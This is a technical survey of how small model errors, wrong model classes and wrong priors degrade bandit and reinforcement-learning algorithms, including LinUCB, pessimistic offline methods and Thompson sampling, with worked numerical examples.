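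A more recent position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), argues that offline training should produce a starting point for adaptation whenever the agent will keep learning from interaction. The argument does not apply when the agent makes a single choice with no feedback, which is the case that simple regret measures. The agent then cannot correct a bad choice, and the only Bayesian alternative to pessimism is to trust the prior.

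## How much can a small model error cost an optimistic agent?

An agent whose model is off by at most ε can lose about ε√d in reward per round, where d is the number of features. On some problems, no agent, optimistic or not, can avoid this loss without trying a large share of the arms. A standard optimistic agent can lose far more, because its confidence bounds shrink as if the model were correct. In one example with two features, an error of 0.01 makes it lose 0.5 per round for 50 million rounds. When actions affect later steps, the loss also grows with the number of steps.

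Theorists call this error amplification, meaning that the loss is larger than the model error that caused it. It did not occur in the first two-arm example, where the agent lost 1 per round and ε was 1.75.

### One good arm that the features do not reveal

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that features can predict values closely everywhere and still be almost useless for finding a good policy. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) adapts the argument to noiseless bandits, where an agent learns an arm's exact mean from a single pull.

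Suppose one of k arms is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. Each arm's feature vector has length 1, and any two vectors are nearly at right angles, with an inner product between −ε and ε. In d dimensions, only d vectors can be exactly at right angles to each other, but about exp(ε²d/8) can meet this looser condition.

If the model's weights equal the good arm's feature vector, the model predicts exactly 1 for the good arm and between −ε and ε for every other arm. A linear model can therefore come within ε of the truth whichever arm is the good one. The features do not rule out any arm, so the agent has to try them one by one, which takes (k + 1)/2 pulls on average.

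For a tolerated loss δ larger than ε, the same construction gives features for which an agent needs at least

½ exp( (d − 1)/8 × (ε/δ)² )

pulls to be sure of finding an arm within δ of the best. An agent that accepts a larger loss needs far fewer. Lattimore and colleagues proved that, for any features and any number of arms, 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen pulls are enough to get within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best arm. The table shows both results for ε = 0.01.

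| Features | Pulls that may be necessary for a loss below 0.02 | Pulls that are always enough for the loss in the last column | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 630 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 5,700 | 2,100 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10¹³ | 7,700 | 0.91 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a guarantee that the loss is at most 0.91 is nearly useless, even though the model is never wrong by more than 0.01. With 1,000 features, raising the tolerated loss from 0.02 to 0.05 reduces the lower bound from 2 × 10¹³ pulls to about 74. The two results don't establish how hard it is to achieve a loss between 0.05 and 0.91.

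### Where the factor √d comes from

A least-squares prediction for an untried arm is a weighted sum of the rewards from the arms the agent has tried. If each of those rewards differs from the model by up to ε, the prediction can be off by as much as ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Suppose there are 100 arms that each have a different feature equal to 1 and all others equal to 0, and one more arm whose 100 features all equal 0.1. The first 100 arms are each worth 0.01 and the last is worth 0. A linear model with all its weights at zero is never off by more than ε = 0.01. But an agent that tries the first 100 arms fits a weight of 0.01 to every feature, so it predicts 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1 for the last arm. This prediction is off by 10ε, where 10 is the square root of the number of features. If the agent also had an arm that it knew to be worth 0.09, it would choose the untried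 arm instead and get 0.09 less reward.

An agent could correct this particular mistake with one pull, but it can't pull every arm when there are exponentially many. Lattimore and colleagues instead use an optimal experimental design to choose which arms to try, which keeps predictions for all the other arms as stable as possible. A 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz implies that a good design can keep the sum of the weights at or below √(2d) for every arm.

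Supervised learning does not have this problem, because the learner is scored on its average error over cases like those in its data. Lattimore and colleagues give the learner's average squared error after n observations as order d/n + ε², with no d multiplying ε². In the example, a learner that fits all 101 arms equally gives every feature a weight of 0.005. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.007, which is below ε and good for a forecaster, even though it overrates the last arm by 0.05. But an agent that acts on the highest prediction picks the last arm, where the error is largest.

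### Features that amplify errors less

The factor √d is a worst case over features, and some features amplify the error much less. *Beyond Least Squares* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2025) shows that, for least squares on data from a fixed distribution, the amplification depends on the Lebesgue constant. This quantity from approximation theory corresponds to the largest sum of weights over all arms.

If the features only sort the arms into groups, the constant is 1, because each prediction is a group average and averaging can't enlarge an error. For Fourier features, which are sines and cosines, the constant grows only as log d. For polynomials on an interval, it grows in proportion to d if the data are spread evenly. Choosing the data by an optimal design would keep it to about √d, but an agent can't always choose its data.

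Adding features sometimes reduces the amplification. For polynomials, *Beyond Least Squares* adds higher powers and penalises only those, which reduces the amplification to a constant as d grows. More data and ordinary ridge regression, which penalises large weights, do not reduce it.

Another possibility is that most of the features are irrelevant. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, assume that only s of the d weights are nonzero. Their algorithm finds an arm within a constant multiple of ε of the best after a number of pulls of order (1/ε)^s times the number of ways to choose s features from d. For two relevant features out of 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 50 million pulls, ignoring constants. For a fixed s, the count is polynomial in d, so sparsity removes the exponential dependence on d but leaves one on s. Dong and Yang proved that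 the exponential dependence on s is unavoidable if the loss must grow more slowly than sε. If the agent can accept a loss of order sε, a number of pulls polynomial in s and 1/ε is enough.

### Regret when the model is slightly wrong

An agent that keeps acting pays for the model error in every round. Lattimore and colleagues analyse phased elimination, in which the agent works through a series of ever longer phases. In each phase it pulls the arms in a near-optimal design, fits the weights, and drops every arm whose estimate is clearly below the best. With k arms, its regret after T rounds is at most of order

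√(dT log(kT)) + ε√d T log T

The first term is the usual loss from learning, and the second is the loss from the wrong model. Because the second grows at least in proportion to T, the average loss per round never falls to zero. The agent does not need to know ε, but if it does, it can loosen its rule for dropping arms so that it almost never drops the best one, which removes the log T from the second term.

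For large sets of arms, *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) gives the standard regret rate as d√T + ε√d T, ignoring logarithms. The two terms are equal when T = d/ε², which is a million rounds for 100 features and ε = 0.01. Before that, uncertainty about the weights adds more regret than the model error does. Afterwards, the agent keeps losing about 0.1 per round. The linear term can vanish if the model error shrinks near the best arm.

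The lower bound uses the hidden-arm construction again. Lattimore and colleagues proved that for some features every algorithm loses about

ε √( (d − 1)/(8 log k) )

per round until it happens to try the good arm. With a million arms, this takes about 500,000 rounds on average. The rate matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, but those factors are large. For ε = 0.01 and a million arms, 100 features give a loss of 0.0095 per round, so the lower bound shows no amplification at all. With 10,000 features the loss is 0.095. An agent with a moderate number of features may therefore lose much less than ε√d per round, though no theorem guarantees it.

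### How an optimist learns the wrong sign

These limits apply to any agent, but LinUCB can lose much more. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a contextual bandit (one in which the available arms change from round to round) where a tiny error leads to a large loss.

Let ε = 0.01 and T = 100 million, with no noise. The true weights are (0.5, −0.5). In the first half of the run the agent has no choice:

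- In odd rounds the only arm is (0.01, 0). The linear model with the true weights predicts 0.005, but the reward is −0.005.
- In even rounds the only arm is (0, 0.01). The same model predicts −0.005, but the reward is 0.005.

Both rewards are off by 0.01, enough to reverse their signs. Least squares therefore gives weights of about (−0.5, 0.5), the opposite of the true weights.

In the second half the agent chooses between (2, 1) and (0, 0). The first arm is worth 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the second is worth nothing. With its reversed weights, the agent predicts −0.5 for the first arm. The bonus is 0.42, so the upper confidence bound is about −0.08 and the agent picks (0, 0). That arm's features are all zero, so pulling it adds no information and the agent makes the same choice in all of the remaining 50 million rounds. It loses 25 million in total, or T/4. (Lattimore and colleagues state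 a prediction of −1 and a regret of T/2, but their own set-up gives −0.5 and T/4.)

A smaller error takes longer to do harm. The bonus must first fall below 0.5, which takes about 70 million rounds in total for ε = 0.01 and about 530,000 for ε = 0.1. But once the run is long enough, the agent loses 0.5 in every round of the second half however small ε is, so no bound of the form ε√d T can hold for the standard algorithm.

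Greedy and pessimistic agents would also reject the good arm, so optimism does not cause the mistake. The optimism bonus is meant to prevent such mistakes, but here the prediction is off by 1 and the bonus is only 0.42. About 500 trials of (2, 1) would bring the estimate above zero, but LinUCB never tries it.

The error grows a hundredfold although √d is only 1.4. This is possible because the environment chose training arms with very short feature vectors. To predict the value of (2, 1), the agent multiplies the average reward of the first training arm by 200 and that of the second by 100. Errors of −0.01 and 0.01 then become −2 and 1, which add up to −1.

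### A bonus for model error

Lattimore and colleagues repair LinUCB by adding a second bonus. For an arm x, the agent adds

ε Σ |xᵀV⁻¹x_s|

where the sum runs over all the arms x_s it has pulled so far and V is LinUCB's data matrix. The sum is the total size of the weights that least squares puts on past rewards when it predicts the value of x. Multiplied by ε, it is the most that model error in those rewards can have shifted the prediction.

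In the example, the weights for (2, 1) add up to 300, so the new bonus is 3. This raises the arm's upper bound from −0.08 to about 2.9, so the agent tries it. Every trial gives a reward of 0.5, and the estimate rises above zero after about 500 trials. The agent stays with the good arm throughout.

The repaired algorithm's regret is at most of order d√T log T + εT√(d log T). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the new bonus in round t by ε√t u(x), where u(x) is the width that LinUCB already uses. As with a correct model, the widths of the chosen arms add up to at most order √(dT log T). Multiplying this sum by ε√T gives the second term of the regret bound.

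This bonus works only if the agent knows ε, or at least an upper limit on it. Too low a value may not fix the original failure, and too high a value makes the agent spend longer on poor arms. Lattimore and colleagues knew of no method with a similar guarantee for unknown ε, but *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) credits a 2020 algorithm with one for average regret and describes later guarantees that hold with high probability. The requirement is stricter when the agent's only task is to identify good arms. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) finds that, without a known limit on the error, assuming a nearly linear model is no better than assuming nothing. However, Banerjee and Gopalan identify conditions under which LinUCB succeeds without the bonus, even when errors are arbitrarily large.

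More recent work reduces the amplification by keeping errors local. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) studies bandits in which an action is a point in a continuous space, such as a combination of two drug doses, and nearby actions have similar rewards. Here d is replaced by γ, the maximum information gain, which measures how much an agent can learn about the reward function in T rounds. An earlier algorithm's guarantee contained a model-error term of ε√γ T.

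The algorithm starts with one region covering all actions. Once a region has enough data, the algorithm splits it into smaller ones and fits a separate model in each. The agent then picks the action with the highest upper bound in any region. The bonus includes a term ε√N, where N counts only the data in the action's own region, so biased rewards elsewhere can't distort the estimate. For a large class of smooth reward functions, the model-error term falls to εT, ignoring logarithms.

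For a common class of moderately smooth functions of two variables, γ is about √T, so after a million rounds the factor √γ in the earlier bound is about 32. The new bound does not have this factor. No method can remove it for every kernelized bandit, because these include linear bandits with the hidden-arm problem. The new algorithm also needs ε as an input.

### Small errors over many steps

In an MDP, slightly wrong values can lead to a large loss, because the agent may repeat the same small mistake at every step. Suppose an agent with a discount factor γ = 0.99 is always in the same state and chooses between actions with rewards of 0.5 and 0.3. Always choosing the better action is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. Choosing the worse action once and the better one from then on is worth 49.8. If the agent underestimates the value of the better action by slightly more than 0.1 and overestimates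 the value of the worse one by the same amount, it chooses the worse action every time. Its return is then 30 instead of 50, so errors of about 0.2% in the values reduce its return by 40%.

The general bound, which Lattimore and colleagues take from Singh and Yee (1994), is that acting greedily on values with a largest error of e loses at most

2e / (1 − γ)

The example reaches this limit. The factor of 2 appears because the agent can overrate one action and underrate another, and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps over which it repeats the choice.

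Learning the values can introduce a second such factor. Lattimore and colleagues analyse an agent with a simulator that it can start from any state and action. The agent estimates the value of its current policy on a small set of well-chosen cases, extends the estimates to all other cases with least squares, acts greedily on the result to get a new policy, and repeats. If linear functions can represent every policy's values to within ε, the final loss is at most of order

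ε√d / (1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.99 and 100 features, ε√d/(1 − γ)² is 100,000 times ε, and the constants in the proof raise the bound to about 2.6 million times ε. When rewards are at most 1, the largest possible loss is 100, so the bound is below that only if ε is less than about 0.00004. This agent does no optimistic exploration, so none of the loss in the bound comes from optimism.

An agent without a simulator also has to find the informative states. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, introduced LSVI-UCB for this purpose and also analysed what happens when the MDP is not quite linear. Their error level ζ limits both the error in rewards and the error in transition probabilities, measured by total variation distance. Over T steps in episodes of H steps, the regret is at most of order

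√(d³H³T) + ζdHT

ignoring logarithms. The second term amounts to ζdH² per episode. For 10 features and 20 steps, an error of 0.001 can cost about 4 out of a maximum reward of 20, and with an error of 0.005 the bound already reaches 20.

This guarantee also requires a larger bonus. In episode k, Jin and colleagues add a term of order ζH√(kd) to the multiplier of the width u. Since u typically shrinks as √(d/k), the extra bonus levels off at about ζdH instead of falling to zero. As with the bandit repair, the designer has to supply the error level ζ.

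The errors from different steps add up in this bound, but they could easily have multiplied. If each step amplified the error from the next step tenfold, ten steps would turn an error of 10⁻¹⁰ into 1. LSVI-UCB avoids this because its linearity assumption also covers inaccurate value estimates, so each step contributes a new error without amplifying the old ones. Dong and Yang place LSVI-UCB and later methods, including a 2022 algorithm by Vial and colleagues, in a group whose loss is at best of order ε√d when the amount of data is polynomial in d and 1/ε.

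Accurate features for values do not always permit such a guarantee. Du and colleagues proved that if total reward is at most 1 and the error in the values is of order √(H/d), an agent may need a number of episodes exponential in H. For example, suppose each episode has 20 choices between two actions, and only one of the roughly one million possible sequences earns a reward. By the near-right-angle argument, 10,000 features can fit the values to within about 0.1 without showing which sequence earns the reward. The agent then needs about half a million episodes on average to find it. With 40 choices and the same number of features, there are about a trillion sequences, but the error only has to rise to about 0.15.

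This result holds even if the agent knows exactly where each action leads, so exploring the transitions better can't help. Du and colleagues also proved it for models whose rewards and transition probabilities are approximately linear, and showed that almost all feature maps allow a hard problem of this kind. The result is consistent with the guarantee for LSVI-UCB because, with 10,000 features, 20 steps and an error of 0.1, that algorithm's bound is about 400,000 per episode, far above any possible loss.

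Low inherent Bellman error is a condition between accurate values and accurate transitions. It is an approximate form of completeness, in which applying the Bellman equation to a linear value estimate gives a nearly linear result. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this essentially the minimal assumption under which value iteration works. In many settings, the loss grows in proportion to such an error. For a fixed dataset, the loss bound of their algorithm grows with the square root of the error, so reducing the error a hundredfold reduces the bound only tenfold.

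## How does pessimism fail when the model class is wrong?

Pessimism protects an agent only while its lower bounds lie below the true values, and a wrong model class can put them above. The agent then picks a bad action because it looks safe. A wrong class can also make a good action look bad, so the agent stays with whatever the dataset already favoured. Collecting more data of the same kind fixes neither problem. On some benchmarks, though, pessimistic agents have behaved well even after training on rewards unrelated to the task.

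### Where the proof breaks

The proof that a pessimist loses at most 2b assumes that every arm's true mean lies within b of its estimate. If the model class is wrong, even the model that best fits the logged data can have an error that b does not include.

Suppose the best-fitting model overstates the chosen arm i by O_i and understates some other arm j by U_j. The chain of inequalities becomes

μ_i ≥ m_i − b_i − O_i ≥ m_j − b_j − O_i ≥ μ_j − 2b_j − U_j − O_i

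so the loss compared with arm j is at most 2b_j + U_j + O_i. Only the first term shrinks with more data. The last one depends on the chosen arm, and the agent tends to choose arms that the model overstates. This is the asymmetry that pessimism was supposed to remove, and one badly overrated arm is again enough to cause a large loss. The guarantee that Jin and colleagues proved for PEVI has the same weak point when the MDP is not linear.

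### A bound that is too high and a bound that is too low

Suppose an agent learns from hospital records about three doses of a drug and assumes that the average benefit is linear in the dose. Individual results have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the agent sets each lower bound three standard errors below the fitted line. For simplicity, let the averages in the records equal the true means.

| Case | | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 |
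|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound too high | True mean | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| | Records | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| | Lower bound | 0.285 | 0.485 | **0.666** |
| Bound too low | True mean | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| | Records | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| | Lower bound | **0.479** | 0.397 | 0.296 |

In both cases some straight line comes within ε = 0.15 of all three means, and in both the agent loses 0.40.

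In the first case, the benefit rises from dose 1 to dose 2 and the line keeps rising, but dose 3 is toxic. The agent has no records of dose 3, yet it rates that dose as the safest choice. Having more data on the other doses made its decision worse. With fewer than about 86 records for each of them, the bound for dose 3 would have been so wide that the agent would have correctly picked dose 2.

In the second case, the dataset already shows that dose 3 works. The 100 records for dose 3 average 0.90, and a pessimist that treated each dose separately would give it a lower bound of 0.75 and choose it. But the straight line also has to fit 20,000 other records, and it predicts only 0.33 for dose 3, so the agent prescribes dose 1. If the hospital later retrains the agent on a million of the agent's own prescriptions, all for dose 1, the prediction for dose 3 is still about 0.32.

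Knowing ε lets a pessimist avoid the first kind of failure but not the second. The agent can widen its bounds to allow for model error, much as the repaired version of LinUCB does. In the first case, an error of 0.15 can bias the prediction by up to 0.60 for dose 3 and 0.30 for dose 2. Subtracting these amounts leaves dose 2 with the higher lower bound, so the agent chooses correctly. In the second case, the same correction only lowers the bound for dose 3 further. An optimist would add the correction instead of subtracting it, try dose 3 and find out that it works.

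### Errors that the data hide

Least squares can select a model that is least accurate where the agent will use it. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, give a construction with two models. Suppose the first is off by 0.01 on every case, and the second is exact on 99% of the cases in the data but off by slightly less than 0.1 on the other 1%. The first model's average squared error is 0.01² = 0.0001, and the second's is slightly below 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, so least squares selects the second however large the dataset is. If the agent's policy then encounters only that 1% of cases, the second model's errors are almost ten times the first's.

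If some cases are C times as common under the policy as in the data, the squared error can grow from ε² to Cε². The pessimist's penalty barely reflects this increase. If 1% of a million records came from the region where the model is wrong, those 10,000 records would be enough to make the noise there look small.

Amortila and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing models in pairs, using only records where the two predictions differ by at least 3ε. In the example, the models differ by 0.01 on most records, so those records drop out. On the remaining 1% they differ by about 0.1, and the first model fits better. With unlimited data, the method's squared error is at most 17ε² for any C, so its guarantee is better than the worst case for least squares when C is above 17. The method does not appear to be computationally practical.

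Ensemble disagreement, which is often used in place of b, has the same limitation. The networks usually share an architecture and a dataset, and differ in their random starting weights or in the sample of records they see. Their disagreement therefore reflects what the data leave undetermined, but not a restriction that all the networks share.

If straight lines were fitted to many random resamples of the first hospital dataset, their predictions for dose 3 would cluster around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.011, although the true value is 0.10. To reject dose 3, the designer would have to subtract more than 32 standard deviations, or 65 with four times as much data. Amortila and colleagues' construction proves the same point more generally. With unlimited data, every ensemble member that minimises squared error converges to the same bad model, and the disagreement falls to zero. Real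 networks seldom reach the exact minimum, so some disagreement may remain, but there is no reason for its size to match the shared error. Jiménez and colleagues' criticism of disagreement as a measure of uncertainty therefore applies to pessimistic methods that rely on it.

### What the guarantees become

Xie and colleagues' Bellman-consistent pessimism considers functions that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data. A policy's score is a lower bound on its true value only if these functions include a good approximation to that value. To ensure this, the cut-off for the allowed Bellman error has to include 39 times the function class's squared approximation error, so the designer must know that approximation error. If the cut-off is too tight, the agent can discard the best approximation and keep functions that overestimate the policy's value.

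With the right cut-off, model error adds a term to the loss of order

√(C(ε_R + ε_C)) / (1 − γ)

Here ε_R is the squared error from failures of realizability, ε_C is the squared error from failures of completeness, and C is again the coverage coefficient for the comparison policy. If both errors are typically about 0.01 before squaring and γ = 0.99, the term is about 2.8 for C = 4 and 14 for C = 100, ignoring constants. The maximum return is 100 when rewards are at most 1. Even compared with the policy that collected the data, for which C = 1, the agent may be worse by about 1.4, and more data do not reduce this gap.

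Amortila and colleagues' pairwise method removes the factor √C and leaves a loss of order ε/(1 − γ), but it needs stronger assumptions. The largest error in the class must be small, not just the typical error, and the class must be nearly complete. The data must also cover every policy the class can produce, which is the requirement pessimism was designed to avoid. The method isn't pessimistic. If the data cover the features well but not the states and actions, no algorithm can remove the √C in general.

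*The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári, 2023) studies how much amplification is unavoidable even with unlimited data, in the simpler task of estimating one policy's value in every state with a linear function. The approximation factor is the estimator's error divided by the error of the best linear function. The table gives the lowest factor that any estimator can guarantee when error is measured as the largest error over all states.

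| States in the data | What the learner sees | Best possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| All | States and features | 1 |
| All | Features only | 2/(1 − γ) |
| Possibly only some | Either | About 1 + (1 + γ)/σ |

The second factor is 200 for γ = 0.99. The third factor is correct to within a constant when γ is large enough. It is unbounded because σ can be zero. For linear functions of a feature vector φ, σ is the smallest singular value of the average of φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ, where s′ is the state that follows s.

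A case with one feature shows what a small σ means. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the data contain only a state with feature 0.9, which always leads to a state with feature 1. If values equal θ times the feature, the Bellman equation is

0.9θ = r + 0.9 × θ

and θ cancels out. The data are then consistent with any value of θ, and σ is zero. If the first feature is 0.91 instead, the equation does determine θ, but σ is only 0.0091 and the factor is about 210.

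### When the class contains the right values

Realizability alone is not enough for offline learning. Three papers prove that even when a class contains the true value function, every algorithm, pessimistic or not, can need an impractical amount of data. None of them assumes completeness, which the positive results usually require.

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) constructs an MDP in which errors multiply from step to step. With d features, each step has d/2 ordinary states that appear in the data and one special state that does not. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary ones divided by √(d/2), so a linear model must give it √(d/2) times their average value. With 20 features and ten steps, errors grow by a factor of about 3.2 per step, or 100,000 overall. To tell whether a policy is worth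 0 or 1, the agent must determine whether random rewards of 1 and −1 average 0 or 0.00001, which takes on the order of ten billion records. A bias of 0.00001 in the fit at the last step would also grow to 1, and more data would not remove it.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) describes a problem with no noise in the data. The agent learns the exact reward and transition probabilities for every action in its dataset, and those actions are chosen in advance as well as possible. One safe action is worth 0.5. The other actions give no immediate reward except perhaps in a small region of feature space, and if there is a reward there, the best of them is worth 1. The region's position varies between problems. With 12 features and γ = 0.99, Zanette's formula implies that a fixed dataset needs at least 630,000 actions to be sure of including one from the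 region. An online agent can solve the problem with 12 policies, because it can locate the region from the transitions and then check it for a reward.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) obtain a similar result when the data cover every reachable state and action well. The agent chooses between an option of known value and one that leads to a random intermediate state. In one version of the problem, half of the intermediate states are reachable and each leads to a reward a quarter of the time. In the other, a quarter are reachable and each leads to a reward half the time. The dataset samples all the intermediate states equally, so an eighth of these records end in the reward state in both versions. The agent can distinguish the two versions only from repeated records of the same state, which are rare when there are many states. If the dataset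 left out the unreachable states, the problem would be easy. Foster and colleagues also prove a version of the result for data that real policies could have collected.

| Paper | Model class | Data | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Linear, correct for every policy | Cover the features as evenly as possible | Order (d/2)^H records |
| Zanette | Linear, correct for the best policy | Best possible fixed choice, with exact feedback | Exponential in d, roughly (1/(1 − γ))^d actions |
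| Foster and colleagues | Two functions, correct for every policy | Cover all reachable states and actions, with C at most 16 | Order S^(1/3) records for S states |

In these problems, a pessimist's lower bound can be valid only if it is too low to be useful. In Zanette's example, a cautious agent takes the safe action and loses 0.5 whenever the hidden region contains a reward. Also assuming completeness would rule out such examples, but adding a single function to a class can destroy completeness, so a larger class is not necessarily safer for offline learning.

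### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that training a pessimistic agent on wrong rewards often does not make it perform badly. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, including CQL and a practical version of Xie and colleagues' method. The tests covered 15 D4RL datasets from three simulated robots and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

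On several datasets for the hopper, a one-legged robot that must move forward without falling, agents trained on wrong rewards often did better than the policy that collected the data. Some beat agents trained on the true reward. On the expert datasets for the other two robots, all five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards. In Meta-World, the two provably pessimistic algorithms mostly matched or beat direct imitation of the data, but CQL did well in only a few tasks.

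Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct". A sufficiently pessimistic agent in effect maximises the reward it is given while staying where it has data. The recording stops when the hopper falls, so the data don't cover what happens after a fall. Suppose all recorded rewards are zero and the agent assumes a reward of −1 for every step it knows nothing about. In a 100-step task, a policy that falls after 30 steps scores −70, while one that stays upright scores 0. The agent therefore learns to stay upright even though the recorded rewards don't favour it. When training with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the records that mark a fall as the end of an episode for the hopper and one other robot. With those records, an agent could treat falling as a known outcome worth zero.

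The effect depends on the data. On the third robot, a simulated cheetah, every recorded episode lasted 1,000 steps whether the policy was good or bad. Agents trained on the cheetah data with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation, except on the expert dataset. They also did worse than agents with the true reward on datasets that mixed many policies, because those datasets gave them more ways to stay within the data. More varied data can therefore do harm when the reward is unreliable. Li and colleagues proved that a pessimistic agent does well if either the reward is correct or nearly every policy that stays within the data is good.

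The finding also weakens the benchmark evidence for pessimism, because a high score may depend more on how people collected the data than on how the algorithm uses rewards. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. The survival instinct may also explain why a penalty doubled the score on a dataset of random behaviour in Ni and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

A wrong model class is a different fault from a wrong reward, and the survival instinct protects against it only if the penalty depends on the data and not on the model. In the hospital example, a penalty based on the number of records would rule out the toxic dose, because nobody in the dataset took it, whereas the penalty computed from the straight line failed to rule it out. Staying close to the data can also do harm if the data are biased against good actions. If doctors had avoided a good treatment out of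 habit, a pessimistic agent would avoid it too, even with the correct reward.

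## What happens to Thompson sampling when the prior or the model is wrong?

Thompson sampling can recover from a wrong prior if the prior gives the true model some probability, although it can lose a lot of reward before the data outweigh the prior. If the true model is outside the model class, more data may never help, and the agent can settle permanently on a suboptimal action or switch between actions forever. Even with the right prior and model class, Thompson sampling can fail if it only approximates the posterior.

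### Exploring by drawing a model at random

Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for allocating medical treatments. In each round, the agent draws one model from its posterior, takes the action that is best in that model and updates the posterior with the reward. The probability that it chooses an action is therefore the posterior probability that the action is best. It doesn't add a bonus or subtract a penalty for uncertainty.

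In the three-arm example where the optimist, the greedy rule and the pessimist each chose a different arm, Thompson sampling spreads its choices across all three. With a flat prior, its belief about an arm's mean reward after n pulls is a bell curve around the sample mean with standard deviation 1/√n. It picks the well-tested arm A about 24% of the time, B 42% and the barely tested C 34%. As data accumulate, its draws from these curves vary less, so exploration fades without a schedule.

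Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) proved in *Thompson Sampling* that the method achieves Lai and Robbins's optimal rate when every reward is 0 or 1. The proof for optimistic methods starts from the fact that the best arm's score is almost never below its true mean. They could not reuse it because a Thompson draw for the best arm falls below the true mean about half the time, even when the posterior is accurate. Their proof instead shows that the agent is very unlikely to go for long without pulling the best arm.

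Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that for any prior over k arms, Thompson sampling's average regret on problems drawn from that prior is at most 14√(kT), which is the best possible rate. The result therefore assumes that the agent's prior is right. Even with the right prior, Thompson sampling can explore badly when arms share structure, as in the three-arm linear bandit.

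### A wrong prior that includes the truth

In a short task, the agent has little time to correct its prior. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give the example of a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves. They compare Thompson sampling with the right prior P and with a wrong prior P′, on problems drawn from P. Over H rounds, the expected rewards differ by at most

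2H² × TV(P, P′) × B

where B is the largest possible gap between two arms' means. TV is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event.

The proof has three steps:

1. Both priors learn from the same data, so in any round the two posteriors differ by at most 2 × TV on average.
2. The probability that the wrong prior changes the agent's choice at some point in H rounds is therefore at most 2H × TV.
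3. After a different choice, the agent can lose at most B in each of the H rounds.

With ten rounds, a distance of 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. At the same distance, the bound reaches the maximum possible reward at 50 rounds, so it is useful only for short tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed priors for which the loss is close to H² × TV/2, a quarter of the upper bound, when H is large and there are many more arms than rounds. The dependence on H² is therefore unavoidable in the worst case.

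Making Thompson sampling more optimistic makes it more sensitive to the prior. In one variant, the agent draws n models and picks the action with the highest value in any of them, which makes both the upper and lower bounds n times larger. Some Bayesian rules have no such bound. For example, if a rule always picks a certain arm whenever the prior gives that arm any chance of being the best, a tiny change in the prior can change every decision.

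Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied Thompson sampling with two arms and two candidate models, one of which is true. Let p be the prior probability of the true model. Over T rounds, the worst-case regret is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1, and they proved matching lower bounds. Reducing p from 0.25 to 0.01 makes √(T/p) five times larger, but regret still grows more slowly than T.

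A small prior probability p on the true model is a problem when one of two arms has the same reward distribution under both models, because pulling that arm reveals nothing about which model is true. The other arm is better, but only under the true model, so at first the agent pulls it in a fraction p of rounds. With p = 0.01, the agent waits about 100 rounds on average for its first informative reward.

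Data can correct a wrong prior because they are rarely strong evidence against the true model. Liu and Li proved that the expected value of 1/(posterior probability of the true model) stays constant from round to round. A standard inequality for such processes then implies at most a 1% chance that the true model's posterior probability ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value.

The shape of a prior can matter even when the prior rules nothing out. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, studied normally distributed rewards with unknown means and variances. Thompson sampling achieves the best possible long-run regret rate with a prior that is uniform over variances. With the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often use because it is meant to carry little information, expected regret grows as a power of T instead of logarithmically.

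The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to small variances, so a coincidence can mislead the agent for a long time. Suppose the better arm has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the agent knows that the other arm has a mean of exactly 0. By chance, the better arm's first two rewards are −0.495 and −0.505. The agent infers that this arm's reward is always about −0.5. Under Honda and Takemura's posterior formula, it then draws a mean above 0 for this arm only about once in 40,000 rounds. With the reference prior, another standard choice, it does so about once in 310 rounds.

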